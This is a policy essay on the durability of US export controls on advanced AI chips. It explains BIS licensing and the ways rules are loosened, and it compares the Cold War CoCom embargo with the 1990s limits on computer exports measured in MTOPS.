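# How durable are export controls on AI chips? The record of earlier technology restrictions

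## What export controls are, and who can loosen them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item to certain places, buyers or uses, or requires a government license to do so. Dual-use controls cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption programs and computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them, while the State Department handles weapons. The Biden administration brought advanced AI chips under these controls in October 2022, when it restricted their sale to China. The processors that train a commercial chatbot can also be used for weapons research. In *Chips, China and Choke Points* (2025), Steinfeld describes the broad aim as slowing Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and other technology relevant to advanced weapons. A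 few weeks before the first chip rules, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that export controls could become a strategic asset if they were "robust, durable, and comprehensive". Washington has since loosened the chip rules and tightened them again, so their durability is the most doubtful of these three qualities.

How easily a control comes undone depends largely on whose agreement that takes. The smallest unit of the system is a single license.

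### One license application

Suppose that in early 2026 a US company wants to sell Nvidia H200 chips, which are data-center processors, to a buyer in Shanghai. The company first looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled items. The entry for AI chips sets performance thresholds, chiefly for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The company then files a license application electronically, and a 90-day review period starts when BIS registers it.

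Under Part 750 of its regulations, which governs license applications, BIS has nine days to approve an application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite both the statute and the regulation behind its objection. BIS treats silence as no objection, so a department's inaction at this stage helps the exporter.

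If the departments disagree, the case goes first to the Operating Committee, whose chair, chosen by the Commerce Secretary, hears the other members and then decides alone. The regulation allows 14 days for the decision, though BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page gives 14 days as an average. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members, of about assistant-secretary rank, decide by majority within 11 days. The head of a dissenting department can then appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. There the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy also decide by majority within 11 days, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA attend without a vote (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The last appeal is to the President,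 who has no deadline.

The maximum times for each step, including the five days for each appeal, add up to exactly 90 days. The wait can be longer, because the count pauses while US officials check the buyer abroad, seek assurances from its government, or negotiate conditions that the applicant has agreed to discuss. Even after granting a license, BIS can revoke it, in whole or in part, without notice.

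The license review policy, the stated rule for judging applications, makes approval more or less likely. It can be a presumption of denial, case-by-case review, or a presumption of approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips for China, those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies apply more readily when they don't face a presumption of denial. A strict review policy therefore stops many sales by discouraging companies from applying.

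### The legal base

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the President. For decades it did so through statutes with expiry dates, which it often failed to renew. The Congressional Research Service counts nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, in which presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers, except for ten months when Congress revived the old act. Expiry dates on the legal authority therefore seem to do little to end controls that presidents want to keep.

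The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) ended that arrangement, and it has no expiry date. Congress made the power to control exports permanent, but not any particular control. The act directs the President to control exports for a list of purposes, such as preserving US military superiority. It also has the Commerce Secretary keep lists of controlled items and threatening foreign parties, require licenses, revoke them and create exceptions. These provisions don't specify any chip or performance threshold. The thresholds are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the act and can rewrite.

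Export control rules are unusually easy to rewrite. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and then defend the result in court if someone sues. Congress exempted nearly everything done under ECRA from those requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. The U.S. Code requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the regulations and to explain why, but the provision sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no veto. A 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which Steinfeld quotes, found BIS "largely free to implement export control policy as it sees fit", within some broad conditions. The exemption also prevents both chip companies that oppose a tighter rule and critics of the China trade who oppose a looser one from using the general law to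 fight it.

Congress also put reasons for loosening controls into the act. Its statement of policy calls for a system that is predictable but flexible enough to meet new threats, and gives no method for choosing between the two. It describes unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources as generally less effective. The act also requires a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether the target of a control can get enough of a comparable item elsewhere to make the control pointless. An exporter can appeal a denied license on the ground of foreign availability.

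Two tools in the regulations reach beyond the list of items. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024), a majority of that committee can add a name, but only a unanimous vote can remove one or change its entry, so the procedure, unusually, makes loosening harder than tightening. But a department that loses a vote to remove a company can appeal to the same two upper bodies that settle license disputes, where a majority is enough, and then to the President.

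The other tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. AI chips would be hard to control without it, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Steinfeld counted eight versions of the rule by 2025, most of them written after 2018. Some cover a type of equipment and others a single company, notably the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. BIS can write a new version without a vote in Congress.

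### Five ways to loosen a control

Most dual-use controls, including the performance thresholds for AI chips, are regulatory, which means that agencies create them by rule and the executive branch can change them on its own. A statutory control is part of an act of Congress, and only another act can remove it unless the first one allows waivers. The table ranks the ways of loosening a control by how many people must agree, from fewest to most.

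| Way of loosening | Who must agree | Speed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that a rule will go unenforced | Commerce | Same day | None in practice |
| Grant a license | Commerce, and the reviewing departments unless outvoted | Up to 90 days, plus stoppages | None to the public |
| Change the license review policy | Commerce, after other departments and the White House have reviewed the change | Weeks | Two committees, in advance |
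| Rescind the rule | As for a change of review policy | Weeks on paper, far longer in practice | Two committees, in advance |
| Amend a statute | Both houses of Congress and the President, or two-thirds of each house | Months or years | Open debate |

The easiest way to loosen export controls is also one of the broadest. Commerce can announce in a press release that it won't enforce a rule, which frees everyone at once, while a license frees one exporter to make only the sales it describes. In May 2025, Commerce made such an announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models. Two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would rescind it.

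A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework was still legally in effect. Commerce had argued that the press release only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce is itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The Act gives Congress 60 days to disapprove a rule by a special procedure. This is a weak check on loosening, because a President who favors the loosening can veto the disapproval.

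Formally rescinding a rule takes the same signatures as any other amendment to the regulations, and nothing in ECRA makes it slow. Yet BIS did not send the White House a final rule to undo parts of the AI Diffusion Rule until 26 February 2026, more than nine months after the press release. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce wanted to replace the framework as well as repeal it, which took more work. The press release had probably also removed the urgency, since companies already had relief.

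A change of review policy can move much faster. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the BIS rule appeared on 15 January 2026 and took effect the same day, with no proposal or comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a press release, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". Tightening can be just as quick. A November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of controlled chips over a network, came into force three days after it was filed (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) described that rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the department issuing a rule may not be the one that decided it.

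Counting the signatures formally required can therefore mislead. The President has the final say on disputed licenses and Entity List decisions, and he can fire the Commerce Secretary, who issues the rules. When the President takes an interest, the changes in the first four rows of the table come close to needing only his agreement.

Only a statute can limit the executive branch's power to loosen export controls, and how much it does so depends on the drafting. In the No Technology for Terror Act of April 2024, Congress wrote a foreign direct product rule for Iran into law, so the executive branch cannot repeal it. But the Commerce Secretary can waive its requirements after finding that a waiver serves the national interest and sending a report to four congressional committees. The provision also lapses after seven years, in April 2031. With a waiver that broad, a statutory control is not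 much harder to loosen than a regulatory one, though the Secretary has to explain the decision in writing.

Congress has also used delay as a safeguard. For countries that the Secretary of State has found to repeatedly support terrorism, the U.S. Code requires 30 days' notice to congressional committees before certain licenses are issued. To lift the finding, the President must first either certify to Congress that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed or send Congress a justification at least 45 days in advance. China is not one of these countries, so a license to export chips there does not require the 30-day notice.

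### Durability and credibility

Durability is how long a control stays in force at roughly its original strictness. Credibility is how far the target, allies and companies expect it to last, and act on that expectation. A control can lose much of its influence over companies' plans while it is still fully in force, as the H200 decision shows. Trump announced the decision, which JD Supra reports came with a 25% fee for the US government, 38 days before the new rule. The presumption of denial stayed in the regulations unaltered during that time, but a Chinese company planning a data center that December had good reason to expect H200s and to put off buying something worse.

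An export control can also lose its effect without anyone loosening it. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc with today's controls on China, argues that technology controls tend to weaken over time as targets adapt and the coalition behind the controls frays. A government gives up less by lifting a weakened control than by lifting one while the target still has no substitute.

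Controls from different decades can be compared using four questions. Who could undo the control: a single department, the President, or only Congress? What triggered the change? How long had the control lasted by then? What had the target achieved in the meantime, whether by building its own version, buying from another country or smuggling?

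## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). A shared embargo can fail in more ways than a purely American control, because any member can stop applying it. CoCom still lasted 45 years, though its members loosened and tightened its controls several times.

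### How the committee worked

The United States, Britain and France planned the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in private talks, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By the end it had seventeen, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down, and noted that members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions. Secrecy suited governments that would have had trouble defending the embargo at home. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reported that the Paris headquarters had no nameplate and no entry in the phone book.

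Members agreed on three lists. The lists for munitions and nuclear materials caused little argument. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, from metalworking machinery to rubber products, at three levels of control. Members embargoed goods on the top level and limited how much they sold of goods on the middle level. They could sell goods on the bottom level, but had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale. Each government applied the lists through its own law and policed its own companies, since CoCom had no power to punish anyone.

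A French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer in Warsaw, for example, first had to persuade the French government, which then took the request to the committee's weekly meeting. Every other member had to agree. A government could in principle go ahead after a refusal by citing its national interest, but a State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about twelve times in thirty years. More often, a government with a difficult case bypassed the committee and settled the matter directly with the other governments, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

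American aid held the group together at first. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while trade in both directions between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. No president carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

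### Britain abandons the stricter controls on China

After China entered the Korean War, the allies embargoed many more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. In September 1952 they set up ChinCom, a sister committee to CoCom, to run the longer list. The gap between the two lists, which officials called the China differential, widened in 1954, when CoCom cut the Soviet embargo list from 265 items to 170.

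The Korean armistice had removed the original reason for restricting exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. *Japan's Postwar Economy*, a study from the late 1950s, reports critics' arguments that the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on to China at some extra transport cost, and that the embargo made China more dependent on Moscow. Companies and newspapers in Europe and Japan pressed their governments for change.

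Exceptions weakened the controls before any government renounced them. In his *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1957), Kalijarvi told the Secretary of State that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956. Much of the growth came through a procedure that required a member only to notify the others after the sale.

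The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes how the talks then failed. On 7 May 1957 France proposed ending the differential within a year. The same day, the United States offered to lift controls on many items if the allies tightened controls on the rest. Two weeks later a small group of delegates proposed a compromise, which the United States and a majority supported but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected.

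On 30 May the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would in future use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. He expected most of the other members to follow, according to Hansard (1957). They quickly did, and in July Japan freed 272 items from control. ChinCom's members had never agreed to the change, but Britain stopped applying the longer China list anyway, and the unanimity rule gave the United States no means of preventing that.

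Lloyd had strong backing at home. In April, Caccia told Washington in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary* that more than 100 members from both sides of the House had signed a motion against the China embargo. London also ran little risk of punishment, because President Eisenhower himself had doubts about the American position. At a news conference on 5 June he said he didn't see much advantage in keeping the differential, and Macmillan thanked him for this in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*.

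The China differential lasted less than five years, and by the end its main effect was to make China's imports cost more. The CIA estimated that ending it would save China about $35 million a year, mostly on roundabout transport and premiums for clandestine purchases. China's recorded imports from the non-Communist world were $408 million in 1956. The agency did not expect the change to give China many goods that it couldn't already get through other countries. The United States kept its own total embargo on China, which the CIA judged to hurt China mainly by closing a market for its exports.

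### Détente and the growth of exceptions

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s because its members had agreed on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. The embargo loosened again in the 1970s, as relations between the superpowers improved. The list shrank only slightly, from 156 items in 1969 to 149 in 1976, according to OTA. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far more than inflation can explain. Computers made up 63% of the 1977 figure.

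The United States was the strictest member and asked for the most exceptions. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Yet American exporters accounted for about half of all the exceptions CoCom approved in the 1970s, probably because they led the world in computers. Many people abroad suspected Washington of using the process to get its companies into the market first. A National Academies panel later looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia and found none, as it reported in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

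Some exceptions mattered militarily. The Nixon administration let a US company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Other decisions were erratic. In July 1978 President Carter refused the US computer maker Sperry-Univac a license to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract went to a French firm. West German officials mentioned the episode to OTA "with some bewilderment", and US companies complained that "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts.

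### Afghanistan and the gas pipeline

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the period of easy exceptions. American politicians were angry to learn that Soviet units had arrived in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had helped to equip. The United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and two more high-level meetings followed by 1985. Members added machine tools, robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and software to the control list, and ended a ten-year argument over computers by removing controls on the less powerful ones.

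During the same months, the Reagan administration also tried to tighten controls without its allies. European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom's rules allowed these sales because its members had never agreed to embargo oil and gas equipment. When Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan responded with sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union that stopped US companies from supplying the pipeline.

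European subsidiaries of US companies could still fill the orders, and so could European companies that made equipment under license from US firms. So in June 1982 the administration extended the ban to both. A factory in Britain or France could now break US rules by fulfilling a contract that was legal in its own country.

The allies were furious. Margaret Thatcher, with British jobs at stake, said that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister talked of "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and deliver. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Krige and Daniels, 2023) calls the fight the low point of CoCom's history. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, eleven months after imposing them and five months after extending them. Lind and Mastanduno describe the Soviet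 Union as "virtually unaffected".

Reagan could impose and lift the pipeline sanctions on his own, and he lifted them because they were damaging the alliance without stopping deliveries of the equipment. The controls that CoCom's members had agreed on together survived the dispute and continued to tighten. The National Academies panel attributed this to the allies' shared belief that Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology were a military threat. It advised Washington to keep sanctions that punish Soviet behavior separate from controls that protect a military lead. Resentment lasted, though, and a 1984 internal memo at ICL, a British computer maker, contained a complaint about American "technological imperialism".

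### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. CoCom had embargoed this equipment, and an honest request would almost certainly have failed under its no-exceptions policy, so the paperwork misdescribed the goods. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, recount that Norway's trade ministry recorded them as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded them as older models that weren't on the embargo list. The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software on site between 1982 and 1984.

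The machines Toshiba sold went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they helped make quieter submarine propellers. In 1987 the United States worked out what had happened, after its analysts found designs more advanced than anything the Soviet Union had previously produced. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet approaches, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, which made cheating look normal. The French government argued that those machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

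Congress responded with the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which for three years banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and barred both companies and their parents from US government contracts. The act made exceptions, including for goods the US military needed. The import ban didn't cover products from Toshiba Machine's parent company, which included most of what American consumers knew as Toshiba, though Galeev and Sastry describe a full ban on Toshiba imports.

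Even so, no other evasion of CoCom's rules drew a comparable punishment. Smugglers had diverted semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s and a powerful VAX computer in 1983. Both helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but the US response was mild. Galeev and Sastry attribute the difference partly to American worries about Japanese competition and partly to how brazen the sale was, since the sellers had not routed the machines through a third country.

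In January 1988 the members agreed to enforce the embargo more tightly and to trim the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. The National Academies panel had argued for doing both. It thought the list covered more than governments could police, and that its length made officials and companies careless about all of it.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

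By the end of the 1980s the Soviet threat was receding, and the embargo was losing its purpose. In 1991 the National Academies recorded a British official's warning that CoCom would stay credible with British business only if it identified the technologies it "should and could" control. He complained of forty years of lists that were hard to understand and harder to apply. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994.

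CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia, and does not target a particular country. Members keep a common control list and tell one another about exports, but each government decides on its own licenses, whereas under CoCom a single objection could block another member's sale. The most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, are on Wassenaar's list, but no member has to withhold them from China. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the shared information for intelligence gathering. The United States has therefore relied on its own rules and separate deals with a few governments to control exports to China.

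### What the embargo did to Soviet technology

The Soviet Union never caught up with the United States in electronics, but nobody has measured how much of the gap came from the embargo. Philip Hanson, who wrote what Lind and Mastanduno consider the authoritative study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the controls contributed to a US lead in electronics of about two to five years. He was judging a program he had run, and his figure is for the whole lead, not just the part that the controls added.

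A later Defense Department estimate, drawing on papers from a Soviet defector code-named Farewell, found that Soviet collection of Western technology had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. That implies a lead well above five years in 1978, which is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate, though the two may cover different parts of the industry. Both estimates put the Soviet Union years behind. About a thousand KGB officers were working on technology theft by the early 1980s. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services.

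How the Soviet Union used Western technology mattered at least as much as how it got it. Managers had production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine could make them miss one. British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite their instructions to specify which way to turn a valve and how many times. Ministries and agencies also bid against each other. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all seek the same IBM computer. By the time Soviet engineers had finished copying a Western factory, Western firms had moved on to newer technology.

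Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, note that the gap persisted both when the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and when it tightened them ten years later. They conclude that its causes were probably internal. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how the Soviet Union would have fared without an embargo. The controls probably added cost and delay to an economy that would have lagged anyway, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how long the delay was.

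### Three lessons and 45 years

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China. Controls that start narrow keep expanding, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect. The target country obtains the technology anyway. Controls also cause conflict among allies, even in conditions as favorable as those of the Cold War. CoCom nevertheless lasted 45 years, although all three problems suggest that such a regime should fall apart.

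The lesson about growth fits CoCom's own list least well. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, fell to 118 in July 1958, and stood at about 150 in the 1970s. A count of items is crude, since one entry can cover far more than another, but OTA also saw an overall trend toward looser controls up to 1979. Most of the growth that Lind and Mastanduno describe began in Washington, with the Defense Department's catalogue of critical technologies in the late 1970s and with sanctions such as those on the pipeline. Within CoCom, the allies could refuse additions they thought excessive. Today's controls on China have no equivalent check, because BIS can add to them on its own.

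The evidence for leakage is much stronger. But the members knew about it throughout, and it didn't end the embargo. Exceptions may even have prolonged it by letting companies make some sales legally and governments disagree without leaving. The unanimity rule also made the embargo look firmer than it was. A single objection could keep an item on the list, and the National Academies panel suspected that members then professed support for controls they no longer believed in and enforced them loosely. An embargo of this kind can stay formally in place for decades while becoming less effective.

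CoCom also survived quarrels among its members. French officials told OTA in 1979 that it was a relic of the Cold War, but also that it was useful. West German officials feared that it might disintegrate if it ever gave China better treatment than the Soviet Union. In 1985 the members agreed to speed up exceptions for China, and the committee lasted another nine years.

CoCom's history is some evidence against the claim that export controls weaken as they age. Its members tightened the embargo after the Korean War began and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, loosened it when relations improved, and ended it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their fear of the Soviet Union seems to have mattered more than the age of the rules. Complying also cost them little, since the Warsaw Pact countries never accounted for more than about a tenth of their trade. Both conditions are weaker for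 China, which is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and poses no direct military threat to Germany or the Netherlands.

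## Limits on computer exports, 1990s to 2006

Computers made up most of the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977, and they stayed hard to control after the embargo ended. The United States still required a license to sell powerful computers to China, Russia and about fifty other countries. Like today's rules on AI chips, the requirement depended on a single threshold for computing power, which presidents raised seven times between 1993 and 2002.

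### The measure and the four tiers

The limits were based on a computer's composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), exporters calculated how fast each processing element could do arithmetic, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the adjusted rates into one figure. The formula did not account for how quickly a computer fetched data from memory. Officials, companies and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

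*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) dates the 195 MTOPS limit to 1992. In February 1994 the Commerce Department raised it to 1,500 MTOPS. Washington had wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main producer, would not accept more than 1,500. Exporters still needed a license to sell Chinese buyers any computer above 260 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a license. For tier 2, which included South Korea and most of South America, they needed a license to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction, and 7,000 for everyone else. Companies could sell almost no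 computers to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

The exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it was dealing with, which GAO thought was especially hard in China. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the number of computer licenses Commerce issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

The limits for tier 3, from the records of GAO, the Congressional Research Service and Commerce, rose as follows:

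| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | At once for civilian buyers, January 2000 for military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | At once for civilian buyers, August 2000 for military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Rule published October 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Rule published January 2001 |
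| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

### How fast the limits rose

The limit for civilian buyers rose from 7,000 MTOPS in the January 1996 rule to 190,000 MTOPS in the January 2002 announcement. This was a factor of 27.1, or 4.76 doublings, in about 71 months, so the limit doubled about every 15 months on average.

That average combines two very different periods. The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half, doubling about every six months. Measuring over a longer period also gives a faster rate than the average. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years, or a doubling about every ten months. But that increase is measured from the old limit of 195, so it includes the large relaxation at the end of the Cold War.

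Ordinary processors improved more slowly than the civilian limit rose. In October 1999 the fastest Pentium III listed in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) was rated at 1,710 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000. That is a rise of 3.5 to 7 times in nearly five years, or a doubling every 20 to 31 months. Over the same years the limit rose more than 15 times, doubling about every 14 months. The comparison is rough, because the 2004 range is wide and the 1999 figure is for one chip.

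Much of the gap comes from officials' choice of benchmark machines. In July 1999 they set the two limits just above the expected ratings of computers with four and eight Pentium processors, which were 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS. In January 2002 they used a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, whose rating was close to 190,000. Between the two decisions, the number of processors in the benchmark machine rose fourfold and the rating per processor rose 3.9 times, from about 1,530 to 5,940, so additional processors and faster chips contributed about equally to the increase. If officials had kept an eight-processor machine as the benchmark, the 2002 limit would have been around 50,000.

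### Why presidents kept raising them

The low limits had become awkward by 1999. A single Motorola G4 chip, at 2,469 MTOPS, exceeded the tier 3 limit for military buyers, and an eight-processor Pentium machine exceeded the limit for civilian buyers. James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls a well-known commercial from that year in which tanks surrounded a "dangerous" Mac.

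Foreign competition mattered less than the administration implied. GAO found in 1998 that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market. Their main global rivals were three Japanese companies, two of which told GAO that they sold nothing to tier 3 countries. The Japanese, German and British governments had controls similar to the American ones. Most of the pressure on the controls came from American products. Commerce did not generally control processors or the parts that connect them, so a company in Shanghai could buy these and assemble a computer that would have needed a license if an American company had exported it fully assembled.

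A buyer could also link many small computers into one large one, a technique called clustering. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), scientists had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts by early 2000. The limit for tier 3 that August was 28,000. GAO pictured clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research center in India. Another Indian center, which advertised its own cluster design, was on the Entity List. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

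Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that expertise in building clusters existed worldwide, including in China, but that running them was harder than building them. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. Parts of the Defense Department disagreed about how much this mattered. Its science office thought clusters had made all the limits ineffective, while its intelligence agency thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. An October 2001 Defense study found that clusters did not match the large machines American vendors sold.

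Computer companies also lobbied for higher limits. The January 2002 increase began with an August 2001 letter from an industry coalition. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, that China was the long-term market, and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit did not rise. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, and senior officials said they lacked the resources to do so.

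The limit blocked few sales at the time. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. The companies seem to have worried mainly about future sales.

### What Congress required

Soon after the 1996 rule, American computers turned up in weapons laboratories. Seventeen were illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia refused to return the machines and agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing center nearby. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems sold another computer, without a license, to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. That computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

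The same month, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 to require exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery. The President could raise the notice level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

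The Clinton administration disliked the notice rule, and the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned that it "could create a bureaucratic logjam". According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, a Commerce official testified that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week. That figure was far too low, since GAO had counted 938 proposed exports under the rule by September 1999, more than ten a week. But the departments let most of them go ahead without a license. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the sale of 4,092 computers to tier 3, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a license.

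The delivery checks were less effective. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that Commerce completed 104 of the 390 checks required for fiscal 1998, all with favorable results. China allowed no checks until an agreement in June 1998, and afterwards it set the schedule. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, though some were for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled. Even when a check took place, the inspector could confirm where the computer was but could hardly determine what it was calculating.

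The waiting period slowed the loosening. The notice level and the military limit announced in February 2000 took effect only on 14 August, and sixteen days later the President announced a higher level. Exporters lobbied for a shorter wait, and in October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days. By early 2001 the procedure was causing little delay. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), a notice level of 28,000 took effect on 28 February 2001, and one of 85,000 replaced it on 20 March.

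Congress had given itself time to object to an increase in the limits but no power to veto one. It had also set no maximum, so a President could raise the limits as far as he liked once he had reported to Congress and the waiting period had passed.

The act did make the controls hard to abolish, and it kept a computer control in force for decades, at levels that the executive branch chose. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he kept them because the act required them, and he advised the next administration to seek its repeal. That December the Bush administration opposed a European proposal to drop MTOPS limits from the Wassenaar list, partly on the ground that US law required them. In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. Presidents were still reporting under the act in 2011, and in 2017 President Trump delegated the task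 to the Commerce Secretary.

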